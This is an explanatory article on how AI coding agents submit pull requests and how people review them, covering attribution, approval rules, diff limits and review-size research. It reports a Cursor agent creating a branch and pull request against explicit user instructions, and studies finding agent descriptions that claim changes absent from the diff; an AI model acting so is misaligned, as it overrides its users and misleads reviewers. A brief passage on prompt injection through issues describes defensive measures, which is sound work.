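# Pull requests and code diffs written by AI coding agents, and how people review them

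## What is a pull request, and how does a coding agent make one?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming tasks with little supervision. It reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands, such as the project's tests, until it has a change to submit. It usually submits the change as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, or as a pull request, which proposes the change to the project and gives people a place to discuss it. In most projects, a person then reads the change before it takes effect. Programmers checked one another's work this way long before coding agents existed.

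Five products come up most often. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, offers Copilot cloud agent (called Copilot coding agent in 2025). OpenAI makes Codex, Anthropic makes Claude Code, and Cognition makes Devin. Cursor is a code editor whose agents can also run on remote machines. All five can end a task with a pull request, but they differ in what a person sees before that point and whose name appears on the work.

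### Repositories, commits and diffs

A repository holds a project's files and their history. Git, the program most projects use for this, records the history as a series of commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. A branch is a line of commits. The main branch holds the version the project treats as current. A programmer who wants to try something starts a new branch from it and commits there, without changing the main branch. Merging brings the commits of one branch into another.

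Git can compare any two versions of a project and print the difference. Here is an invented example. An online shop shows 50 products to a page. It has 101 products, but the site offers only two pages, and nobody can find the last product. A programmer fixes the function that counts the pages:

```diff
--- a/shop/paging.py
+++ b/shop/paging.py
@@ -14,8 +14,9 @@ def page_count(total_items, page_size):
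     """Return the number of pages needed to list all items."""
     if total_items == 0:
         return 1
-    pages = total_items // page_size
-    return pages
+    full_pages = total_items // page_size
+    leftover = total_items % page_size
+    return full_pages + (1 if leftover else 0)
 
 
 def page_slice(items, page, page_size):
```

The first two lines name the file, once for the old version (`a/`) and once for the new one (`b/`). The numbers between the `@@` signs show that this block covers eight lines of the old version, starting at line 14, and nine lines of the new one. Git adds the name of the surrounding function to help readers find their place. A block with such a header is called a hunk, and a file with edits in several distant places has several hunks.

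Below the header, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. Lines with neither sign are unchanged context, and by default Git shows three of them on each side of a change. An edited line appears as one removal and one addition. The size of a diff is usually measured in changed lines, which are the removals plus the additions. This fix has five changed lines, two removed and three added.

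The bug came from the operator `//`, which divides and throws away the remainder, so 101 products were counted as two pages. The new code gets the remainder with `%` and adds a page if anything is left over. The diff does not show the code elsewhere that calls `page_count`.

### Review, approval and merging

A pull request is a request that a project merge one branch into another. On GitHub it has a page with a title, a description, the list of commits, the combined diff and a comment thread. Opening it normally starts continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on each proposed change and report a pass or a failure on the page. Reviewers read the diff, comment on particular lines, and then approve the change or ask for revisions. Many projects require one or more approvals before anyone can merge. A maintainer, a person with the right to decide what enters the project,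 decides whether to merge. An author who is not finished can open the pull request as a draft, and GitHub blocks the merge until someone marks it ready for review.

### From an issue to a pull request

Suppose a customer reports the missing product, and a developer writes up the report as an issue, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests. The developer can assign the issue to Copilot as they would to a colleague, which makes them the delegator, the person who gave the agent its task. GitHub sends the agent the issue's title, description and any comments posted so far. The agent doesn't receive later comments on the issue, so the delegator has to post any further requests on the pull request. If a colleague comments on the issue an hour later that an empty shop should show zero pages, the agent's change will not reflect it, and a reviewer who reads the whole issue may hold the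 change to a requirement the agent never received.

A stranger can also plant instructions in an issue to steer the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. To guard against this, GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository start the agent, hides everyone else's comments from it, and filters out text inside HTML comments, which people reading the issue don't see.

The agent then gets its own copy of the project. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment where the agent can explore the code, edit it, and run tests and linters (programs that flag style breaches and likely mistakes). The environment runs on GitHub Actions, which many projects also use for CI, and GitHub destroys it when the session ends. Copilot can push commits to only one branch, normally a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`, so a bad edit cannot reach the main branch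 on its own.

Codex's cloud version works similarly, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. Codex creates a container, an isolated environment for running software, and checks out the repository at the branch or commit the delegator selected. It runs the project's setup script with internet access. After that, the agent has no internet access unless the delegator allows it. The agent runs terminal commands in a loop to edit files and run checks. If the repository has an `AGENTS.md` file, the agent gets the project's test and lint commands from it.

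For the shop's bug, an agent might write a test that asks for 101 products, see it fail, change the function and see it pass. This is weaker evidence if the repository had no earlier tests of its paging, because the fix then only has to pass a test written by the same model.

Cursor says that, besides running the test suite, its agents can start the application, click through it in a browser, and attach screenshots, videos and logs to the pull request. A reviewer can then see the change working without running the branch. This evidence is useful, but a video shows only the path the agent clicked through.

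Copilot also runs security checks before it finishes. It uses CodeQL to search the code for known kinds of vulnerability, looks up any new dependencies in a database of security advisories, and scans for passwords and keys that should not be in the code. Copilot code review, GitHub's separate AI reviewer, also reviews the changes, and Copilot tries to fix any problems found. Most of these checks look for familiar kinds of flaw, and they can't establish whether the code shows the number of pages the shop's owner wants.

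Copilot then commits its changes to its branch, but it cannot run `git push` itself and has only a restricted way of sending the commits. Each commit message links to the session log, where a reader can follow what the agent did. Since April 2026 the commits have also carried a cryptographic signature, as GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced. The signature shows that the commit came from the agent and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the code is correct.

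When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, it always opens a draft pull request and asks that person for a review when it finishes. It also writes the title and description, and since July 2025 it has updated them as it handles feedback. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) presented the updated text as an at-a-glance view of what has changed. A reviewer who arrives late gets a current summary. But the summary comes from the same agent that wrote the code, so if the agent misunderstood the task, the description may repeat the misunderstanding.

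The project's CI may not run at this point. By default, GitHub does not run a project's workflows (its automated jobs) on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". Workflows can have access to secrets such as passwords for other systems, and an agent's change could alter the workflow files, so GitHub advises people to inspect the change before they click. Administrators can turn this safeguard off. If they leave it on, a delegator who first opens the pull request may find that the agent has run tests in its own environment but the project's official checks have not started.

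Copilot works on a task for at most 59 minutes and opens exactly one pull request for it, in one repository. GitHub suggests breaking complex work into smaller tasks, which leaves the user to split it. At the end of October 2026, GitHub (2026) added "projects" to its Copilot app. The user describes a goal that may span several repositories, and Copilot runs as many agents as the work needs and returns the resulting pull requests, so one request can now lead to several reviews.

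### Comments that turn into commits

A reviewer can ask for a change by mentioning `@copilot` in a comment. According to GitHub, the agent then starts a new session, keeps the context of earlier sessions on the same pull request, and by default pushes new commits to the same branch. It responds only to people with write access. GitHub recommends that reviewers submit their comments together. The agent can also try to fix a failing CI run or a merge conflict, which arises when two branches have changed the same lines in different ways.

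The other products work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a comment that mentions `@codex` and makes a request starts a cloud task that uses the pull request as context, and Codex can push a fix to the branch if it has permission. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes the same use of `@claude`, which also works in issues.

A human author may discuss a review comment and argue that the reviewer is mistaken, while an agent treats it more like an instruction and quickly writes new code. Each round adds commits that nobody has read, so a reviewer who approved an earlier version has to look again.

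### A diff on screen, a branch, or a pull request

A pull request is the most public way for a coding agent to hand over its work, but the person who assigned the task can also see the work earlier. Coding agent products differ a good deal in whether they encourage this.

The person who gave the agent the task can first see its change as a diff on their own screen, before the change enters the project's history. GitHub says Copilot's command-line version can ask even earlier, prompting the user to approve or refuse an action such as modifying a file or running a command. In other tools, the agent edits the files directly and the user looks afterwards. OpenAI's *Review* describes a pane in the Codex app that shows all uncommitted changes, meaning edits that exist on disk but not yet in any commit. The user can keep or discard the entire diff, one file or a single hunk, and can comment on individual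 lines for Codex to address. Because the pane shows all uncommitted changes, it mixes any edits the user has made with the agent's.

This kind of review leaves almost no trace. GitHub says, in arguing for its cloud agent, that decisions made in such local sessions are lost unless someone commits them. If the delegator threw away two bad attempts at the paging fix before keeping a third, the pull request contains only the third. Public records of pull requests don't show this stage at all.

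The middle form is commits on a branch, which is where Copilot stops when a delegator starts it on GitHub's website with a typed prompt and does not ask for a pull request. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* describes the intended routine, in which the delegator opens the diff, asks for refinements in further prompts, and clicks "Create pull request" once satisfied. Tasks that arrive through other services, such as Slack or Jira, go directly to a pull request. Codex cloud works similarly to Copilot on the website. It presents an answer and a diff, and the delegator decides whether to open a pull request or ask for more work.

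Pushing a branch and opening a pull request are separate steps. When a fault in April 2026 stopped Cursor's agents from opening pull requests, users reported it in the company's forum thread *Cursor Cloud Confused About Branch Names*. The reply said that the commits and the branch had already reached the remote repository, and that users could create the pull request by hand.

Cursor, by contrast, normally has its agents open a pull request. In August 2026 a user complained that an agent had made a new branch and a draft pull request against explicit instructions. A reply in the thread, *Cloud Agent ignored explicit “no new branch/PR” instruction and repo rule*, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that the software around the model instructs it at every turn to create or update the pull request, and that this instruction overrides both the user's message and the repository's rule files.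 The reply called the result unintended for cases like this one, and said the only supported way to keep an agent on an existing pull request's branch was to mention `@cursor` in a comment on that pull request. Graphite, a code-review service that can start Cursor's agents, also describes them as opening a draft pull request for review.

Depending on these defaults, pull requests that look nearly identical can have had different amounts of human review when they arrive. One that began as a branch may have gone through several rounds of changes with the delegator before anybody else saw it, while one that began as an assigned issue exists before anyone has read its code.

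### The delegator and the maintainer

An agent's pull request can have two kinds of reader. The first, the delegator, knows what he or she asked for and why, and can usually watch the session. GitHub lets the delegator see the agent's reasoning, the files it reads and the changes it makes, and send it further messages to steer it while it works. The delegator's main question is whether the diff matches the request.

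A maintainer who did not assign the task starts with the title, the description, the diff, the CI results and perhaps a linked issue. In the paging example, the person who assigned the task remembers the customer's complaint and can check that 101 products now give three pages. The maintainer first has to work out that a remainder was the problem, then check whether another part of the shop's code had been compensating for the old count. If the issue gives little detail, the maintainer depends on the agent's description to learn what the change is for.

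Often the delegator and the maintainer are the same person, as in a project that one developer runs alone, where the only reviewer already knows the task. At the other extreme, an outsider can run an agent on a personal copy of an open-source project and send the result to maintainers who have never heard of the person or the task. Reviewers therefore differ in how much they know about the task, and you can't tell from an approval how much the reviewer knew.

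### Whose name appears on the work

A pull request shows the account that opened it and the author of each commit. A commit message can also end with a line beginning "Co-Authored-By", which credits another author.

Copilot's involvement is the easiest to trace. Its commits name Copilot as author and the person who delegated the work as co-author, and the pull request itself comes from Copilot's account. GitHub (2026) counts such pull requests among those "authored by bots". Since June 2026, a project's automatic release notes have listed these changes under the delegator's name "with @copilot" instead of under Copilot alone (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). The exception is pull requests from automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after some event. GitHub attributes those to the person who set up the automation.

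When Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, it uses that developer's Git installation and settings, so the developer usually appears as the author and the agent is credited in a co-author line. *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, by the software company DeployHQ, explains that this line names the Claude model by default and that users can turn it off with one setting. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives a default co-author line for Codex, but the line appears only if the user enables a feature that OpenAI's *Config basics* listed in April 2026 as experimental and off.

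In March 2026, a user analyzing AI-assisted contributions asked on OpenAI's forum why Codex commits seemed to carry no identifying marker (*Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*). In that user's data, Claude's commits often had the co-author line, the author's name or email address identified Devin's and Copilot's, and Codex's had no such marker. This is one person's observation, but it agrees with OpenAI's documented defaults.

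Whose account a Cursor pull request appears under seems to depend on a setting. TradingGoose's *Cursor*, a page about launching Cursor's agents from an outside automation tool, lists an option, off by default in that tool, to open the pull request as Cursor's GitHub app. This suggests that the pull request otherwise appears under the account of the person who delegated the task. Even then, the branch name can show that Cursor was used, because Cursor's branch names begin with `cursor/`.

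A maintainer cannot assume that a person wrote the code just because no bot is named on the pull request, and researchers who try to count agent pull requests have the same problem.

### Whether the delegator may approve

GitHub does not let people approve pull requests they created, so that a required approval comes from someone else. But when an agent opens a pull request from a bot account, the bot is the formal author, and the person who requested the work could approve it as if they were an independent reviewer.

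GitHub has closed that gap for Copilot, though its rule has changed. In mid-2025, where a project required approvals, GitHub did not let the delegator approve at all. By May 2026, the delegator could approve, but the approval did not count toward the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* gave the same rule in September 2026, although GitHub's page on the agent's risks still says that the delegator cannot approve. Under either version, somebody else has to approve before the merge.

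But this holds only where the project requires approvals. GitHub lists human review before merging among its protections for every repository, but this protection works by preventing Copilot from marking its own draft as ready, approving it or merging it, which leaves those steps to a person. In a repository without an approval rule, the person who gave Copilot the task can do them all alone, even without reading the diff.

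When a developer opens a pull request from their own account with code from Claude Code or Codex, the usual rule against approving one's own work still applies. If another vendor's bot opens the pull request, that rule alone would presumably let the developer who assigned the task approve it, so a project that wants an independent reviewer may have to require an extra approval.

A second reader no longer has to be a person. In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let its AI reviewer give approvals that count toward the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and GitHub cancels the approval when new commits arrive. In late August, GitHub had extended automatic AI reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub did not specify in the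 September announcement whether the AI reviewer's approvals can count on those pull requests too. If they can, a project could satisfy its approval rule for an agent's change without anyone having looked at it except the person who delegated it.

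## What can a reviewer learn from a diff, and what does it leave out?

A diff lists every edit, so a reviewer of the shop's paging fix can be sure that merging the branch changes nothing else in the project's files. The reviewer can also work out from the new lines that the function now returns 3 for 101 products. The unchanged context lines show that an empty shop still gets one page.

It is harder to tell whether these were the right edits, because that often depends on code and facts outside the diff.

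### A caller that the fix breaks

Suppose the shop's front page has a "New arrivals" box. The shop lists products from oldest to newest, so the box shows the last page of the list. The programmer who wrote it noticed that `page_count` missed a partly filled last page and, instead of fixing the function, added one to its answer:

```python
# shop/new_arrivals.py (the pull request does not change this file)
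def newest_products(items):
    # page_count misses a partly filled last page
    last_page = page_count(len(items), 50) + 1
    return page_slice(items, last_page, 50)
```

Before the fix, `page_count` returned 2 for 101 products, so this code requested page 3 and the box showed the newest product. After the fix, `page_count` returns 3, so the code requests page 4 and the box is empty. The old workaround failed only when the number of products was an exact multiple of 50. Now the box is always empty, because the code requests one page past the last.

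The diff does not show this fault because the agent did not edit `new_arrivals.py`. The function still takes two numbers and returns one, so a type checker reports no error. The agent's own test, which expects three pages for 101 products, passes. CI would catch the fault only if the project already had a suitable test of the box. Otherwise a reviewer has to search the repository for other uses of `page_count`, or happen to remember the box.

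The correct pull request would also have deleted the `+ 1`. A diff lists only the edits somebody made, so it looks the same whether another edit was forgotten or wasn't needed.

The shop may also already have a function that divides and rounds up. The agent's three new lines would then duplicate it, but they would look just as reasonable in the diff. The diff also leaves out what the agent tried and dropped. For example, the agent may have first changed the page template, then decided the fault was deeper in the code. With Copilot, a reviewer may find those attempts in the session log. The five lines also don't show that a customer could not find a product. A reviewer can see that the count now rounds up, but not whether the shop's owner wanted a third page or a slightly longer second one.

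### Understanding the change

Reviewers struggled with these gaps long before AI agents wrote code. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 reviewers from 16 product teams, categorized 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Many interviewees named understanding the change as their main challenge, although they weren't asked about it specifically. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time". Interviewees also complained about time and scheduling, and Bacchelli and Bird traced all of these complaints to the effort of understanding the change.

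In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. One explained that a small change in unfamiliar code can require reading much more code than the change itself. 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. The programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that demands the most understanding.

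Reviews at Microsoft found fewer defects than people expected. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of managers and 44% of programmers, but only 14% of review comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a missed corner case. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that reviewers often do not understand a change well enough to find its deeper faults. Their interviews support this, but they did not know how many defects each change contained, so the low share of comments about defects may partly reflect changes that had few. The evidence also comes from one company and relies largely on people's accounts of their own reviewing.

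The reviewers filled the gaps by reading the description, running the code, sending emails and, 20% to 40% of the time, talking to the author in person. When an agent writes the pull request, the reviewer can still talk to the person who delegated the task. That person knows what they asked for but may not know why the agent chose one edit over another.

### Comments that point outside the change

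Reviewers who know the surrounding code put some of that knowledge in their comments. On an agent's pull request to the project cybersemics/em, one reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in a file the pull request did not change.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (October 2026), Farrag counted review comments that named something outside the files the pull request had changed and already in the repository when the agent started work. The study covers 92,042 comments that people wrote on particular lines of agent pull requests dating from December 2024 to September 2026, in 2,034 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. A program extracted file paths, links and code names from each comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the agent's work.

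That was true of 6.5% of the comments. Most of these named a function, class or other definition. To estimate how often names match by accident, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size. There, 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains a small part of the result.

Such comments were more common in larger projects. The odds (comments that name outside code, divided by those that do not) rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 1.59. If 6.5% of comments in one project name outside code, that would mean roughly 8.6% in a project with ten times as many code files. Most of the rise was between small projects and those with a few thousand code files. The estimates for larger projects are too imprecise to show whether the rise continues.

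The odds rose at almost the same rate for human pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories, 1.41 times against 1.40 for agents, so the agents may not be the cause. Farrag's main statistical comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared under some other reasonable ways of modeling the data. Where the difference did appear, it was largest among small repositories, although an agent works from the part of a repository it has found and should miss the most in large ones. A simpler explanation is that a larger project has more existing code for reviewers to mention, whoever wrote the change.

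The 6.5% probably understates how often reviewers refer to code outside the change. The program looks for names, so it misses comments like "we already have a helper for this". It also ignores common names that it cannot tie to a few places. Farrag used language models and some human readers to check 600 comments from agent and human pull requests. On the agent pull requests, about 82% of the program's hits were correct, but it had found only 59% of the true references. Correcting for both errors gives a share of about 9%, but this is rough because the estimate of what the program missed rests on only 21 comments.

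The study also cannot count omissions that reviewers never noticed. If no reviewer remembers the New arrivals box, none will comment on it, and the pull request will look complete. A low share of comments about omissions could mean that agents handle the surrounding code well, or that reviewers don't look beyond the diff.

There is some evidence that these comments concern edits the author had left out. Across agent and human pull requests, 10.9% of the outside files that reviewers named were part of the pull request by the time it ended. Authors changed a named file 11.7 times as often as another file from the same folder. Farrag could not establish that the comments prompted the edits.

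### The description is the agent's work too

Information missing from the diff usually goes in the description. The Microsoft reviewers wanted authors to use it to explain what had changed and why, though some complained that authors described one change while making several. Some authors also annotate their own diffs before review, which a study at Cisco linked to fewer defects found per thousand lines.

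But when an agent writes the description too, it will probably leave out whatever it missed while editing, such as the New arrivals box. It may write that the change affects only the product list, and a reviewer who believes this has less reason to search for other callers.

Several studies have examined pull request descriptions using AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub. Its subset from popular repositories contains 33,596 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code from December 2024 to July 2025.

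*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the style of agents' pull request descriptions. Codex used the most headings and lists relative to the length of its text. Copilot and Claude Code wrote long descriptions, and Copilot's had many code blocks. Cursor wrote mostly plain and unusually polite text. Reviewers left the most comments on Copilot's pull requests, the longest comments and the highest share of positive ones on Claude Code's, and the highest share of negative ones on Cursor's.

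Watanabe and colleagues associate better-structured descriptions with faster reviews. The comparison is weak because it covers only five agents, which differ in much besides the headings in their descriptions, and does not separate pull requests by type of task. The median time to close a pull request was about a minute (0.02 hours) for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. Hardly anyone reads a new change and decides on it in a minute. Codex shows delegators the diff before they open a pull request, so many of them had probably already decided, and the headings can have had little effect on the speed.

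### Does the description match the code?

Studies comparing how well agents' and people's descriptions match their diffs get slightly different results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones. It used language models to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the two lists were. The agents' descriptions were slightly closer to their diffs, averaging 0.94 against 0.93 for people's on one model and 0.83 against 0.78 on another, where 1 is the closest possible.

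Pham and Ghaleb (2026) sampled 647 agent pull requests and 571 human ones in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*. Agents' commit messages matched the code change more closely, with a typical similarity of 0.72 against 0.68 for people's. People did slightly better on the description of the whole pull request, at 0.88 against 0.86. Pham and Ghaleb also found that projects removed agent-written functions sooner than human-written ones.

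The two results conflict less than they seem to. Pham and Ghaleb compared the description with the commit messages, while Ogenrwot and Businge compared it with the diff. An agent writes both the description and the commit messages, so both can contain the same mistake. The differences are small in both studies.

Similarity is also a poor test of whether a description is true. "The page count now rounds up" and "the page count now rounds down" would probably score about equally well against the paging diff, because they use nearly the same words about the same function, though one is false. Scores like these can show that a description is on the right subject, but a reviewer needs to know whether each claim in it is correct.

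Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that do not match the code. They scored 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions appear in the diff, and whether its wording suits the type of task. For example, a description loses points if it mentions new tests but the diff contains no test file.

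The scoring flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and under 1% for the other three, though the sample had only 220 pull requests by Claude Code. The researchers then read 974 pull requests by hand, many of them already flagged, and found 432 whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all. Of those descriptions, 45.4% listed changes that were not in the diff, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text.

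The 1.7% figure is uncertain. In a check against 600 hand-labeled pull requests, about a quarter of the flags were wrong, and the scoring missed 45% of the clear mismatches. The scoring works best on crude mismatches. If the agent wrote "updated every place that uses the page count", the claim might well pass because it mentions no type of file, even though the New arrivals code contradicts it.

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Gong and colleagues connect this gap with reviewers' trust, but Copilot accounts for much of it. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. It opens its draft before the work is finished, and the researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some of the flagged pull requests may therefore be abandoned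 drafts, which nobody would merge however much they trusted the agent. For the other four agents, the merge rates work out from the study's figures at about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest. The difference is still clear, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but a poor description and poor code could easily come from the same failed attempt.

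Some of these faults are easy to catch. If the description claims a new test, the reviewer can look for a test file in the diff. Claims about code outside the diff take longer to check, and that code is where a reviewer most needs the description.

### What tests in the diff add

A test in the diff is a claim that a computer can check. The sentence "101 products now give three pages" may be false, but if the agent writes it as a test, CI runs it and reports the result. The reviewer can also see from the test how the agent understood the requirement. If the shop's owner wanted a longer second page instead of a third, the misunderstanding is easy to spot.

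Edits to existing tests deserve particular attention. If the shop had an old test that expected two pages for 101 products, the agent would have to change it to make CI pass. The reviewer would see that edit in the diff and learn that somebody had once considered the old behavior correct, perhaps because other code relied on it.

Agents seem to include tests fairly often. In *VeeReview* (October 2026), Dautovi and Wu matched 1,454 agent pull requests from AIDev with human ones from the same 741 repositories, created within 90 days of each other and similar in size where possible. Tests appeared in 32.5% of the agent pull requests and 23.7% of the human ones. The agent pull requests also linked to an issue more often (29.7% against 11.6%), which gives a reviewer somewhere to look for the reason behind the change.

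Dautovi and Wu next asked whether the tests suited the change. They used the V-model from systems engineering, which pairs each level of design with a level of testing, from single functions up to the customer's requirements. For single functions, they applied a fixed rule to pull requests that changed working code, checking for a test in the diff or an existing test file with a related name. They found one for 57.7% of the agent pull requests where the rule applied and 51.6% of the human ones, although they had predicted that agents would do worse.

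Among pull requests that were alike in size and in whether they linked an issue, the advantage fell from 6.1 percentage points to 3.1, with an interval that included zero. Adjusting for whether the diff contained tests as well removed the advantage, but that adjustment takes out part of what the rule was measuring.

For the other three levels, a language model judged the evidence, and agents led by 16 to 18 points. There is little reason to rely on those figures. The researchers required the combined verdicts of the model and the rule to match human labels at least 80% of the time, but they matched between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the level. The two human raters barely agreed with each other either, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to the model. When the researchers ran the same pull requests again, a quarter of the verdicts changed.

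The simple count of pull requests with tests is more dependable, though it covers only projects where both agents and people work. The agent pull requests that Dautovi and Wu could not match included tests even more often, 45.8% of the time. The presence of a test also doesn't show that it checks the right thing. The paging fix would pass the rule for single functions if the shop had an old file called `test_paging.py`, even if the only test in it was for an empty shop.

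## Do reviewers find fewer defects as a diff grows?

The common advice to keep pull requests small because reviewers overlook more defects in large ones is probably broadly right. But the usual limits, 200 changed lines or at most 400, come from a 2006 study by a software vendor, which did not measure how many defects reviewers overlooked.

### Three measures of a review

The simplest measure of a review is the number of defects found. Defect density is that number per thousand lines reviewed. The detection rate is the share of the change's defects that the reviewer finds. Judging how much reviewers miss requires the detection rate, which is the hardest of the three to obtain because someone has to know how many defects the change contained.

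Suppose a programmer changes 100 lines of the shop's checkout code and introduces five defects, of which the reviewer finds three. A later pull request has 1,000 changed lines. Of these, 800 come from moving 400 lines of existing code to another file, which Git counts as 400 lines removed and 400 added. The move introduces no defects. The other 200 lines are new and contain ten defects, of which the reviewer finds six.

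| | 100-line change | 1,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 5 | 10 |
| Defects found | 3 | 6 |
| Defects missed | 2 | 4 |
| Defects found per thousand lines | 30 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |

The reviewer was equally careful both times, but the defect density fell by four-fifths. Someone who saw only the densities might conclude that the larger change had overwhelmed the reviewer.

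The density of defects found is the density of defects present multiplied by the detection rate, so a drop can come from either factor. If reviewers detect 60% of defects in both a small change with 50 defects per thousand lines and a large one with 10, they find 30 per thousand lines in the small change and 6 in the large one. Large changes often contain moved code, renamed functions or generated files, which tend to have few defects per line, so the density found would fall with size even if the detection rate stayed the same.

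Density can also stay the same when a reviewer misses a larger share of the defects. If all 1,000 lines were new and carelessly written, with 100 defects, and the reviewer found 30 of them, the density would be 30, as in the small change. But the detection rate would have halved, to 30%.

### The Cisco study

The 200-line and 400-line limits come from Smart Bear Software, now SmartBear, which sells a code-review tool called Code Collaborator. In the ten months ending in May 2006, 50 Cisco developers used the tool to review every change to MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product, before it entered the project. Smart Bear summarized its data from 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines of code, in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article on AgileConnection.

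Defect density dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density was also low when reviewers read fast, so the company advised going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It added that anyone above 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Smart Bear derived its third rule, to stop after 60 minutes, from the first two, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. It said many other studies also supported the time limit.

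The size and speed limits are both based on defect density. Smart Bear used density to measure how effective reviewers were, reasoning that if two reviewers look at the same code, the one who finds more defects has done better. That holds for the same code, but the Cisco reviews covered different code, written by different people, with an unknown number of defects in each change.

Smart Bear's method of counting defects makes the density even harder to interpret. According to a blog post about the full study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the company did not fully trust the defects logged in its tool. It picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random, read the discussions, and counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. A reworded comment could therefore count as much as a fix for a crash. The average was 32 defects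 per thousand lines, and reviewers found no defects in 61% of the reviews.

Because so many reviews are empty, the results for small changes depend a good deal on arithmetic. One defect found in the five-line paging fix gives a density of 200 per thousand lines, and a reviewer of a 1,000-line change would have to find 200 defects to match it. Reviews of very small changes will therefore have densities of either zero or very high values, and a chart of density against size will have its highest points at the small end almost regardless of what the reviewers do.

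Smart Bear also reported that reviewers found defects at a fairly steady pace. In 94% of the reviews, the pace was under 20 defects an hour, regardless of the size of the change, and the company told readers to expect about 15. If a reviewer finds 15 defects in an hour and then stops, the defect density is 75 per thousand lines for a 200-line change and 15 for a 1,000-line change. If the larger change is all new code with five times as many defects, the reviewer has missed most of them. But if most of it is moved code, the reviewer may have found every defect.

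The speed limit has the same weakness. Suppose the shop's reviewer reads new code at 200 lines an hour and skims the moved code in 12 minutes. The 100-line change takes half an hour. The 1,000-line change takes 72 minutes, or about 830 lines an hour, far above Smart Bear's limit. A chart of density against speed would show a fast reviewer who found few defects per line, though the reviewer read the new code at the same pace both times and found the same share of its defects.

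Smart Bear only observed reviews as they happened. A controlled study could have settled some of this, for example by giving reviewers the same code in small and large portions. In the AgileConnection article, Smart Bear said it was leaving out its statistical methods and how it handled experimental control, and referred readers to its book. According to the blog post, the study also had no comparison group that reviewed the same software in formal inspection meetings, although Smart Bear claimed its lighter method found just as many bugs in much less time.

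SmartBear had a commercial interest in the results. It sold the tool, used it to collect the data, did the analysis, and still uses the study to market the product. The measurements may be right, but this is a reason to want independent confirmation.

SmartBear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* claims that a reviewer who covers 200 to 400 lines over no more than 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. This goes beyond the data, because the document measures defect density by the number of defects found, "not how many there are", and calculating the percentage found requires knowing how many were present. The figure may also be too high. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research, cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the commits that reviewers approved, though the share of reviews that missed bugs is not the share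 of defects missed.

### Notes from the author

Most surprisingly, in the roughly 15% of reviews where the author had added notes to the diff before the reviewer saw it, reviewers never found more than 30 defects per thousand lines and most often found none. Defect density varied widely in the other reviews.

Smart Bear considered two explanations for the low defect density. The optimistic one is that authors who have to explain a change notice their own mistakes and fix them before the review starts. The pessimistic one is that the notes make reviewers less critical. If the author points out that a line calls a certain function, the reviewer checks that the call is there and doesn't ask whether the code should call the function. The two explanations predict opposite detection rates, but nobody knew the actual rates.

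Smart Bear chose the optimistic reading after looking through 300 annotated reviews, in which reviewers often argued with the notes or thought about consequences elsewhere in the code. The blog post's author found the pessimistic reading easier to believe and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which Smart Bear did not report. Code authors may also have annotated the changes they had prepared most carefully anyway.

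The optimistic explanation may not apply to agents, even if it is right for people. It depends on the author rethinking the work while explaining it, and an agent may generate a description at the end of a session without doing that. The pessimistic explanation depends only on the reviewer, so it could apply to agents' work too.

### What the 3.2 million lines count

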